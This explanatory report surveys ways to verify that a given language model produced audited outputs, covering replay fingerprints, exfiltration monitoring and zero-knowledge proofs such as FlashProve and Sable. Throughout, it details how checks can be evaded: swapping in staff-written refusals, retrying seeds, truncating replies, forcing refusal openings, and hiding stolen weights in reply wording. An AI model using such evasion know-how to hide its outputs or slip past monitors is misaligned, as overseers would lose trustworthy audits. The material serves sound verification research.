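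A fingerprint needs more data when the two machines match less closely. On Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63 to detect, with near-perfect accuracy, a server that stored its working memory in 8 bits. When a Qwen model ran on one type of chip and the checker used another, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes respectively. The running case's million tokens would therefore need between 0.3 and 32 megabytes, compared with 1.3 terabytes for the activations of every layer.

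A checker already has the model's weights, so it learns nothing new about the model from the fingerprints, but an auditor could use them to recover activations. Eight numbers per token are far too few to rebuild a list of 8,192 activations. However, an auditor who could request compressions of the same token with 1,024 different random matrices would have 8,192 equations and could solve for the whole list. The server should therefore use one fixed matrix for each audit.

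### Detection results

*DiFR* tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts each, which gave up to a million tokens per setting. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch from a faulty server scores worse than one from an honest server, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the smallest batch tested that reached an AUC of 0.999 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

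| Fault on the server | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | Can't detect it |
| 4-bit weights | 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Working memory stored in 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reached with 10,000 tokens | Can't detect it |

The results are a little weaker when false alarms have to stay below 1%. Under that limit, the AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.977 with 300 tokens, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1. Differences between chips hid the small temperature change, but the researchers could detect it when the server and checker used the same kind of chip.

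In the running case, a single 500-token reply would usually be enough to expose a 4-bit substitute. Token-DiFR detects 8-bit versions within a few thousand tokens, while the statistical tests in the previous section had trouble with them even after 100 or more replies. It is also harder to fool than a simpler check that measures how probable the recorded tokens are on average. When the researchers adjusted the faulty server's temperature to bring that average back to normal, the simpler check failed, but Token-DiFR still detected the fault.

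When the researchers ran the correct Qwen3-30B-A3B weights with different software, from Hugging Face, the average margin was 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit model's 0.05. They left those runs out of the honest baseline. A regulator would also have to decide which differences to accept as honest, and a developer whose software differs from the checker's could fail an audit without having cheated.

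The researchers also checked five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for the top-scoring token every time, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's and SiliconFlow's scores matched what the companies advertised, while those of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra matched less closely. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. This check suits open models, but a dishonest service could pass it by running the real model only when a customer asks for the top-scoring token.

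None of these tests covered speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Replay should still work if the server also records how it chose each token, but each variant of the technique would need its own checking rule.

### What a passed check leaves open

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 replies in the running case contain dangerous instructions. The developer could replace them with polite refusals written by its staff, run the real model over the refusals and record the fingerprints, and all 200 would match. Token-DiFR would catch this, because sampling with the seed would not have produced those words. The two methods work best together. Fingerprints still stop a developer from saving money with a cheaper model,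 since it must run the real one to produce them.

Token-DiFR cannot detect selective retries if the developer chooses the seeds. A developer that dislikes a reply can try another seed and record only the second reply, which passes replay because the right model did produce it. If the model breaks the rules 10% of the time on every prompt, retrying each bad reply once would cut the expected number of recorded violations from 200 to 20. The auditor should therefore supply the seeds. This is simple with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, which already accepts a seed with each request.

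When there is too much traffic to replay in full, a checker can replay a random sample. If a developer altered 1% of its replies, the checker would need to draw about 460 for a 99% chance of including at least one altered reply. The developer must not be able to predict which replies the checker will draw.

### Bounding what a server could leak

Developers can use replay to protect their weights as well as to prove their honesty. An intruder who controls a server could steal the weights by hiding small pieces of them in the wording of ordinary replies. A limit on outgoing data can't stop this entirely, because the service still has to send replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate in a summary of their work that services now send out about a terabyte of tokens a day.

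The system has three parts. The server that receives customers' requests logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the model version. A separate, isolated server replays a random sample of the log. Security staff then investigate any differences that rounding doesn't explain.

The benefit is a limit on the amount of information that could escape unnoticed. At each position $t$, the checker accepts a set of tokens $A_t$, which contains the seed's choice and any token close enough to be an honest rounding difference. A sender who has to stay within that set can convey at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits there, so a whole reply can convey at most

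$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position carries no information if the checker accepts only one token there. In the running case, a free choice among 131,072 tokens would carry 17 bits. If the checker accepted two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the average would be 0.02 bits per position, about 0.1% of the 17 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking cut the data a thief could hide in the replies to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount. At that rate, a thief sending out a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would need more than 200 days instead of about one. The running case's 400 gigabytes would take about 80 days instead of ten hours. The limit is a worst case that applies whatever method the thief uses, provided the thief has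 no other way to send data out, the logs are complete and the checking server can be trusted. Nobody has published the same measurement for a model as large as the one in the running case.

The paper is inconsistent about how often this protection causes false alarms. Its abstract puts the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged below 1%, its introduction gives 0.01%, and its results are curves showing the tradeoff between false alarms and leakage. Either rate would be a nuisance, since the million honest tokens in the running case would set off about 100 false alarms at 0.01% and 10,000 at 1%.

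### Monitoring without a fixed end

Any test with a fixed rate of false alarms will flag an honest server if it runs for long enough. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a solution that adds up evidence across replies and limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

The method first measures how often an honest server's replies contain a mismatch at a position where the seed's top two candidates were clearly apart. Call this rate $q$. The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

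$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet, and the monitor chooses it from earlier replies only. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a reply without one halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. On a compromised server, four suspicious replies in a row would raise it from 1 to 915.

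The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, shows that evidence that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring $q$, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. They run seven versions of the monitor, each with a different definition of "clearly apart", and average the evidence.

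The gap matters because simple mismatches are common. On four open models, between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one, though mismatches made up less than 2% of all tokens. The researchers also tested the token categories from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. This rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of the honest streams of 250 replies. Rinberg and colleagues left the choice of alarm rule to whoever runs the system, so the false alarms are a flaw in this rule, not in their bound.

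The new test raised no false alarms in the experiments. It caught every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seed were much harder to catch, and on the two mixture-of-experts models the test detected at most 1.7% of their leaks within 250 replies. The undetected leaks carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Seeds still need as much protection as passwords, because at 0.03 bits per token an attacker could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 17 replies. Leaking the running case's weights at that rate would take about 100 trillion tokens.

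The 1% guarantee holds only if the prompts, hardware and software are the same as in the honest period when the researchers measured $q$. The auditor's 2,000 prompts are very different from everyday conversation, so the monitor would need separate measurements for them. Independent tests would also help because Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote this paper, *DiFR* and the Rinberg paper.

### Who holds the weights

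All the replay methods so far require the checker to have the full model, which the developer wants to keep private. There are three obvious places to put the model.

| Where replay runs | What happens to the weights | Who sees the auditor's prompts | Whom the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate server owned by the developer | They stay with the developer | The developer | The developer |
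| A trusted third party | A 400-gigabyte copy leaves the company | The third party | The third party's honesty and security |
| A secure enclave, hardware whose operator can't read its memory | They stay encrypted outside the enclave | Only the software in the enclave | The chip's maker and the enclave's software |

A separate server works well against intruders and rogue employees, the threats Rinberg and colleagues designed it for. It gives a regulator much less assurance, because a developer willing to swap the model on one server could swap it on both. It still makes cheating harder, since more staff would have to know about it and the records would have to agree.

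A third party would solve that problem but create another copy of the weights that could be stolen. It would need hardware able to hold 400 gigabytes of weights, but the hardware could run more slowly than a commercial service. Developers and auditors would both have to accept the third party because it would hold both sides' secrets, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA shows why developers might refuse. In theory, an enclave looks like the best of the three options.

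The checker should confirm that its weights match the developer's published commitment. Otherwise, a perfect replay shows only that both machines ran the same model, not which model it was. The regulator would receive the number of rule-breaking replies, the commitment, and a pass or fail result for the replay, which together take up well under a kilobyte.

### Opening one path through the computation

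Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid rerunning the whole model. The server commits to all the activations behind a reply with a Merkle tree, the structure that lets it open one entry without the rest. The checker then follows a random path backwards from the output:

1. It picks a random number in the output and asks the server to open it, along with all the activations in the previous layer that feed into it.
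2. It takes the matching weights from the committed model and checks that they produce the number the server gave.
3. It picks one of those earlier activations at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

In initial tests, checking single activations at random missed model substitutions because the differences appeared mostly in late layers. Checking a path of activations fixes this by tying the output to the real input. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this method caught every substituted model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge activations failed. The server's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof.

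This evidence is statistical and falls short of proof. It mainly concerns models whose behaviour differs substantially, so a light fine-tune that weakens one safeguard might pass. The method also exposes part of the model, as Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge. In a simplified version of the running case, with one matrix per layer, each step opens 8,192 activations and 8,192 weights, so a path through 80 layers reveals about 655,000 of the model's 400 billion weights. Opening one path for each of the 2,000 replies could reveal up to 1.3 billion weights, more than the whole output matrix contains. The method suits checkers who are allowed to see some of the model. The alternative is to hide the opened values inside a cryptographic proof, which takes more work.

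Another protocol uses two servers that both have the model, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where their calculations disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, then checks only that step. With 80 layers, seven rounds are enough to find the layer. The referee never runs the full model, so a regulator could play this role if the developer and a third party each had a copy.

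### Spot checks of fine-tuning

Replay can also check training, which matters to auditors with grey-box access because their fine-tuning usually runs on the developer's servers. If the developer skipped most of the fine-tuning, the model would look safer than it is, and the auditor would see only a weak result.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small updates, each based on a few examples. The developer can save the weights at regular intervals and commit to each saved copy and to the order of the examples. A checker then picks a few intervals at random, repeats the updates in each one from the saved weights at its start, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The checker needs the saved weights themselves, not just their hashes, because the comparison has to tolerate rounding differences. Starting each interval from a saved copy stops those differences from building up over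 the whole run.

Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the checker repeats 50 of them. If the developer skipped the work in 100 intervals, the checker has a better than 99% chance of noticing. If it tampered with only one, for example to plant a backdoor, the chance is 5%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch a developer that skips a lot of work than one that makes a single malicious change. They also take a lot of storage. In the running case, 1,000 full copies of the weights would fill 400 terabytes, although many fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on to the model, which takes much less space to save.

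## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model produced an output

Replay needs a checker that holds the weights, and opening one path through the computation exposes some of them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The developer runs the model on its own machines and attaches the proof to the reply, and anyone can check it against the published commitment without seeing the weights. ZKProof (2022), a reference text from a community that develops standards for these proofs, describes them as a way to prove mathematical statements while keeping the supporting data confidential.

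For a language model, the checker knows the commitment $C$, the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$. Only the developer knows the weights $W$ and the salt $s$. If $F$ is the program that runs the model, the developer proves that it knows some $W$ and $s$ for which

$$C = \text{Commit}(s, W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W, x) = y$$

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers call the party that makes the proof the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The method needs three properties:

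- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a dishonest prover has only a tiny chance of getting a proof accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Formally, a proof system is zero-knowledge if someone who knows only $C$, $x$ and $y$ could write imitation proofs that look exactly like real ones. The real proofs then can't reveal anything more about $W$. This doesn't contradict soundness, because the imitator is allowed to choose the verifier's random questions in advance, which a real prover can't do.

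Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. A proof that the total is 5 doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, but the total itself still rules out many pairs. A model's reply likewise reveals some information about the model, so a proof doesn't prevent distillation.

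### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose a server multiplies two matrices and returns $M$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

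The checker picks a random vector, say $r = (1, 2)$, and computes $Br = (17, 23)$ and then $A(Br) = (63, 143)$. It also computes $Mr = (63, 143)$. The two results agree, as they must if $M = AB$. If the server had returned 51 in place of 50, $Mr$ would have been $(63, 145)$ and the check would have failed.

The server must not know $r$ before it returns $M$. If it knew that $r$ was $(1, 2)$, it could return a bottom row of $(45, 49)$, which is wrong but also gives 143. The entries of $r$ must also come from a large range, since an unlucky choice such as $r = (1, 0)$ ignores the second column and would have missed the 51. Proof systems therefore do all their arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$, and draw each entry of $r$ from 0 to $p-1$. If a row of $M$ contains an error, then once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one value of the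 entry that multiplies the error can hide it, so the check misses the error with probability at most $1/p$.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in 1977. For two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, it takes about 200 million multiplications, compared with 550 billion for computing the product the ordinary way.

*Maverick* (2026), a checking system, applies the idea almost directly. The user's computer has a server compute the matrix-vector products, then checks them with stored random combinations of the weights. For a model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the user stores 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no work beyond running the model. But someone who sees the inputs and outputs of a matrix can solve for its weights, as the section on activations showed, so the system suits open models better than secret ones.

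### From one product to a whole network

Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum. The top-left entry above is $1 \times 5 + 2 \times 7 = 19$, and a prover can convince a verifier of that total as follows:

1. It draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line $a(t) = 1 + t$ gives 1 at $t=0$ and 2 at $t=1$, and $b(t) = 5 + 2t$ gives 5 and 7.
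2. It sends the verifier the product of the lines, $g(t) = 5 + 7t + 2t^2$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19$.
4. The verifier picks a random $t$, say 3, and checks that $g(3) = 44$ equals $a(3) \times b(3) = 4 \times 11$.

A prover who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different polynomial, such as $6 + 6t + 2t^2$. At $t=3$ this gives 42, so the last step fails. Two different quadratics agree on at most two points, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most $2/p$.

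With lists of 8,192 numbers, each round pairs up the entries and replaces each pair with the value of the line through it at the random point. This halves the lists, so after 13 rounds each has a single number left. One comes from the weights and the other from the activations that entered the matrix, so the second number is a claim about what the previous layer produced. The verifier checks that claim with another sumcheck and continues backwards through the layers until it reaches the prompt, which it already knows. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses this backward order so that the prover never has to hold more than one layer's working data at a time.

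The prover can generate the random questions itself, so nobody has to be online to ask them. It hashes everything it has written so far and uses the digest as the next random number, which it can't predict before committing to its earlier answers. It can keep altering its proof until the digests happen to suit it, so designers account for repeated attempts. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims for a chance of at most $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, that a dishonest developer ever succeeds, even after $2^{64}$ attempts.

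### Rounding and other non-linear steps

A model also uses operations that are inefficient to express as sums and products, such as rounding and the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. Proof systems handle these with a table that lists the correct output for each allowed input. The prover then shows that every input-output pair from these operations appears in the table.

Suppose each pair is encoded as one number, the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the computation used 1, 2 and 2. The prover states how often it used each entry (once, twice and never), and the verifier compares two sums of fractions at a random point $X$. With $X = 5$:

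$$\frac{1}{5-1} + \frac{1}{5-2} + \frac{1}{5-2} = \frac{1}{5-1} + \frac{2}{5-2} + \frac{0}{5-3} = \frac{11}{12}$$

If the prover had used an invented entry, 4, the left side would contain $1/(X-4)$, and no choice of counts on the right would make the two sides equal except at a few values of $X$.

Working modulo a prime $p$ creates two problems. First, adding the same fraction $p$ times gives zero, so the check would miss an invented entry that a prover used exactly $p$ times. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion and a proof for a 16,384-token text needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime. Second, an equation that is false for ordinary integers can hold modulo a prime. For example, $3 \times 5 = 1$ modulo 7. Solberg's proofs therefore also show that every intermediate number stays too small to wrap around.

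### Tying the proof to the weights, and masking them

Each sumcheck leaves the verifier with a number that depends on a whole matrix of weights, and an ordinary Merkle tree can't confirm that number without opening the whole matrix. Provers therefore extend the weights with a Reed–Solomon code before committing to them. The code fits a curve through a list of numbers and adds many more points from the same curve. For example, weights of 3 and 5 lie on the line $3 + 2t$, which continues 7, 9, 11. If the prover changed the 5 to a 6, the line would become $3 + 3t$ and the list would be 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, which differs everywhere except at the start. Because changing one weight changes most of the extended list, opening a small random selection of entries is enough to catch the change.

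Each entry the prover opens would reveal something about the weights, so the prover mixes in random numbers. For example, to hide a weight of 5, it picks a random mask $m$ and commits to points on the line $5 + mt$. The entry at $t=1$ is $5 + m$, which is equally likely to be any number and so reveals nothing by itself. But the entry at $t=2$ is $5 + 2m$, and anyone who has both can work out the weight. The prover therefore needs at least as many random numbers as the entries it will ever open, or it has to make a fresh commitment before they run out. It masks the sumcheck polynomials in a similar way.

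### From zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM, published in 2024, combined sumcheck with table lookups and a special method for attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It took about 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, meaning one run of an input through all the layers, for a model with 13 billion weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) cites the zkLLM paper when it puts such proofs at thousands of times the cost of running the model. For a model the size of the running case's, the only earlier result was VerInf's, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

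Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and other institutions worked on it with Anthropic. They tested it on Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights, using a version that someone else had compressed to four bits per weight.

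| Measure | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | about 17 tokens per second |
| Proof for one request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparing the commitment | about 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
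| GPU time compared with ordinary processing of the same text | 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

At the batch speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds; VerInf took more than 5,000 times as long. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to three choices. The prover's work depends on the roughly 17 billion weights the model uses for each token, not on all 400 billion. The prover handles finished texts in batches, and it streams the weights from the host computer's memory, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

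The limit of about 16.5 million requests per commitment comes from the masking. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, and each batch holds 24 requests. After that, the developer has to prepare a new commitment. An audit of 2,000 prompts would use 84 batches.

Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the overhead in the table is measured against prompt processing, in which a server reads a text that already exists. Writing a text takes three to five times as long by the *DiFR* estimate, so the proofs would take perhaps 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as writing the replies. That is still far too much for all of a company's traffic. Proving even one request in a hundred would take nearly as much GPU time as reading every text once.

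### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the top-scoring next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An auditor who wants to rely on a whole reply has to ask for a check on every token. Anthropic's team found that this made no measurable difference to speed. The proof doesn't cover random sampling. Solberg also points out that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. In the running example, a developer could remove the dangerous second half of an answer this way.

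A verifier has to get any commitment from a source it trusts, not only from the service it is checking. FlashProve's commitment covers only the weights, so a changed safety filter would not affect the proof.

Claude helped write FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote machine-checked proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the release includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, while the C++ verifier has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A regulator that had to defend a finding in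 court might prefer to recheck the disputed replies with the slow verifier.

### The running case

Suppose the developer's model is a mixture of experts like Llama 4 Maverick, and each of the 2,000 requests fills FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, counting the prompt and the 500-token reply. The audit covers about 2.05 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take a little over five hours, which would cost about $15 at an assumed $3 an hour. Proving the requests one at a time would take about 33 hours.

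The proofs total about 38 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights, and reveal none of the weights. Checking them one after another takes about nine and a half hours. Using 24 threads to check a single proof is hardly faster than using one, so the auditor would do better to check 24 proofs at once. Checking all the proofs this way would take about half an hour if the computer had enough memory.

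FlashProve supports only mixture-of-experts models, so it could not do this audit for a dense model that uses all 400 billion weights on every token. If it supported dense models and the compute grew in proportion to the number of weights used, the audit would take around 130 GPU-hours.

The proofs show that the model produced the outputs even if the developer is dishonest, without requiring trust in a third party or a chip maker. They protect the other secrets less well. The developer still sees all 2,000 prompts, because it runs the model on them. The regulator can't check the proofs itself without seeing the prompts and replies, so it still relies on the auditor's check and count unless somebody also proves the count, which the next section covers.

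### The model in the proof and the model in use

A proof needs a computation with exactly one right answer. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which doesn't give one, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always picks the top-scoring token. This version is close to the original but not identical. Solberg cites FlashProve's own tests on Wikipedia text, where its top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Over a 500-token reply, that is 34 to 47 different choices. Some of the gap probably comes from the four-bit weights, since compressing other models to four bits changed their top tokens about as often in the replay experiments.

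Exact checking, which requires every token to be the integer model's top choice, fails on ordinary replies. FlashProve scored 192 replies from conventional floating-point software and none met this requirement, so an honest developer could not have proved any of them under that rule.

The developer could avoid this by generating the audit's replies with the integer model. All 2,000 proofs would then succeed, but customers use the floating-point model, so the regulator would again have to ask whether the tested model is the one in use. FlashProve also offers a looser rule, which accepts tokens near the top of the integer model's ranking. Ticong notes that passing this rule does not establish how the text was produced. A refusal typed by the developer's staff might pass if it were likely enough under the model.

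### When a proof fails

A looser rule still needs a cutoff, and some honest replies will fail it. The developer can't produce a proof for those replies, and the auditor notices. Whether a proof exists depends on the hidden activations, so a missing proof leaks information about them even if every finished proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. Song argues that any failure rate above zero lets an outsider tell two secret configurations apart after enough queries.

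Suppose that proofs for a certain prompt fail 1% of the time under one system prompt and never under another. An outsider who sends the prompt 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing a failure under the first system prompt and no chance under the second. Each request reveals at most one bit this way, so the audit's 2,000 requests could leak at most 250 bytes. That is far too little to steal 400 gigabytes of weights, but enough to answer a few well-chosen questions about a hidden prompt.

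Failures cause a second problem that seems worse for an audit, because the auditor can't tell whether a proof is missing due to rounding or cheating. If the regulator excuses failures on 5% of the 2,000 replies, the developer can withhold up to 100 proofs, and it would naturally pick those for the dangerous replies. The auditor could count every unproved reply as a violation, but that would punish an honest developer for rounding errors.

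### FlashProve-Next and its tolerances

FlashProve-Next, which Song published as an independent researcher in November 2026, leaves the floating-point service unchanged. While the model runs, the software records the numbers that pass between steps. Afterwards, a prover commits to this record and proves that a random sample of steps is correct. Each proof recomputes a step precisely from its recorded inputs and accepts the server's output if it is within an allowed rounding error. If the precise answer is 100.8, the server recorded 100, and the allowance is 1, the step passes. The check of the next step starts from the recorded 100, so errors do not build up as they do when an integer model runs alongside for a whole reply.

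The commitment covers more than FlashProve's. It includes the number formats, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule, and the proof can also cover hidden reasoning without revealing it. The commitment is close to the four-leaf one in the running case but has no leaf for a separate safety filter, which would need its own commitment.

Because the proof checks only a sample of the work, it can accept some wrong work. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, a sample of $k$ steps misses all of it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. Song requires this probability to be below $2^{-104}$, so that the chance of at least one of $2^{64}$ attempts to cheat succeeding is at most $2^{-40}$. If half the work is wrong, each sample halves the chance of missing it, so 105 samples are enough. The system samples from three pools of work, which gives the totals below.

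| Wrong work tolerated | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| just under 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| just under 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| just under 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song chose the loose tolerance of one half to catch cheats that save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong, so the proof fails. The shortcuts that still pass and save a lot of work are unusual. One blanks out the model's record of the earlier text in all layers above the sixth, in a model with 80, which would save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt. Song calls this shortcut exotic and hasn't measured how it affects the quality of replies.

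In a safety audit, the developer could cheat differently, by forcing the first 20 tokens of a dangerous reply to be the opening of a refusal and letting the model write the other 480. The model would probably go on refusing, and only 4% of the tokens would break the sampling rule, which is below even the strictest setting in the table. A random check might land on one of the 20, but the developer could discard that proof and try again. Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output, or against a provider that redraws its own random numbers until it gets a reply it likes. FlashProve-Next is therefore more useful to customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model than to a regulator who suspects that a developer has altered an answer.

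To close the leak from failed proofs, Song aims for at most one honest failure in about a million responses, or roughly a 0.2% chance of any failure in the running example. In tests on five models, the rounding allowances rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic and none of 1.96 million rows of other work. These results are encouraging, but the tests are too small to confirm the target alone. With 315 samples per proof, the target allows about three failures per billion samples, and a clean run of 1.85 million can only rule out rates above roughly 1.6 per million. Confidence in the target therefore also depends on the mathematical bounds for rounding errors, and on the assumption that the chips' software respects them.

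Song lists several open problems. The faster version of the prover still lacks a proof that it is zero-knowledge. The system also doesn't yet fully hide the model's design, because the developer's published profile reveals the rough dimensions of a dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token). The demonstrations are also small. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and a test on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B left the opened weights public. Nobody has yet shown that the approach takes less compute than FlashProve at 400 billion weights.

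### Sable, for auditors who may see the weights

Sable also uses the exact approach, but without the secrecy. Like FlashProve, it replaces the model with an integer version, but it proves the whole reply: every token, the stopping rule, and the random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a number that the customer supplies, so a developer can't retry until it gets a reply it prefers. The developer also can't cut a reply short, which FlashProve's proof would not reveal.

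Solberg proved a 4,096-token text for Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. The integer version, which makes the computation exact, picked the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. To avoid the mismatch, Solberg proposes that the developer serve the integer model to customers too. On the same GPU, it generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for one user and at 79% of the speed for 32 users, but took 2.7 times as long to process prompts for the 32 users.

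Because Sable doesn't mask anything, each proof exposes a little of the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. If that figure held for the running case's larger model, the audit's 2,000 proofs would give an auditor about a tenth of the proofs needed to reveal all the weights. Solberg recommends Sable for open models and intends to add zero knowledge later, which may not add much proving time. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to proofs of this general type for about 3% more proving work. However, Solberg expects that fitting the standard techniques to Sable's layer-by-layer prover will need its own analysis.

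| | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation proved | Integer version of the model | Random sample of the real floating-point run | Integer version of the model |
| Random sampling of tokens | Not covered | Covered, within the tolerance | Covered exactly |
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden in the design, with one proof still open | Exposed after about 19,000 proofs |
| Largest model proved in full | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active | 4 billion weights, with reduced test settings | 32 billion weights |
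| Proof size | 18.8 megabytes | about 8 megabytes | 111 to 500 megabytes |

### Size, timing and design

A proof can keep every weight hidden and still reveal information through its size, its timing or the information needed to check it. If a proof grew with the length of the model's hidden reasoning, its size would reveal that length. Song requires that size, arrival time and waiting time not depend on any secret, which in practice means padding short proofs and delaying fast ones.

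FlashProve does not solve the problem of timing leaks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. An audit can avoid most of this leakage more easily than a live service can. The developer in the running case could generate all 2,000 proofs in private and deliver them together on an agreed date, so the auditor never sees how long each one took.

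FlashProve also hides only the model's weights. The verifier must know the architecture, including the number of layers and the width, to check the computation. FlashProve-Next instead publishes upper limits on the model's size. A developer could set these well above the true values, though this would make the proofs larger. Outsiders would still see each new commitment, so they would learn when the developer changed its model.

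## Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores and training claims

A regulator can learn little about a model's general behavior from a proof that the committed model produced one reply. Regulators and customers usually want to check broader claims, such as "this model answers at least 80% of this test correctly" or "these novels were not in its training data". To prove a score, a developer has to prove that the model produced many outputs and that those outputs were marked correctly. Claims about training data are harder to prove, because the proof also has to cover how the developer trained the model.

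### From replies to a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) presents the first general system for proving a model's test scores. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on the test as usual, and generates a proof that each answer came from the weights with that hash. The developer then combines the proofs into an attestation that anyone can use to confirm the score.

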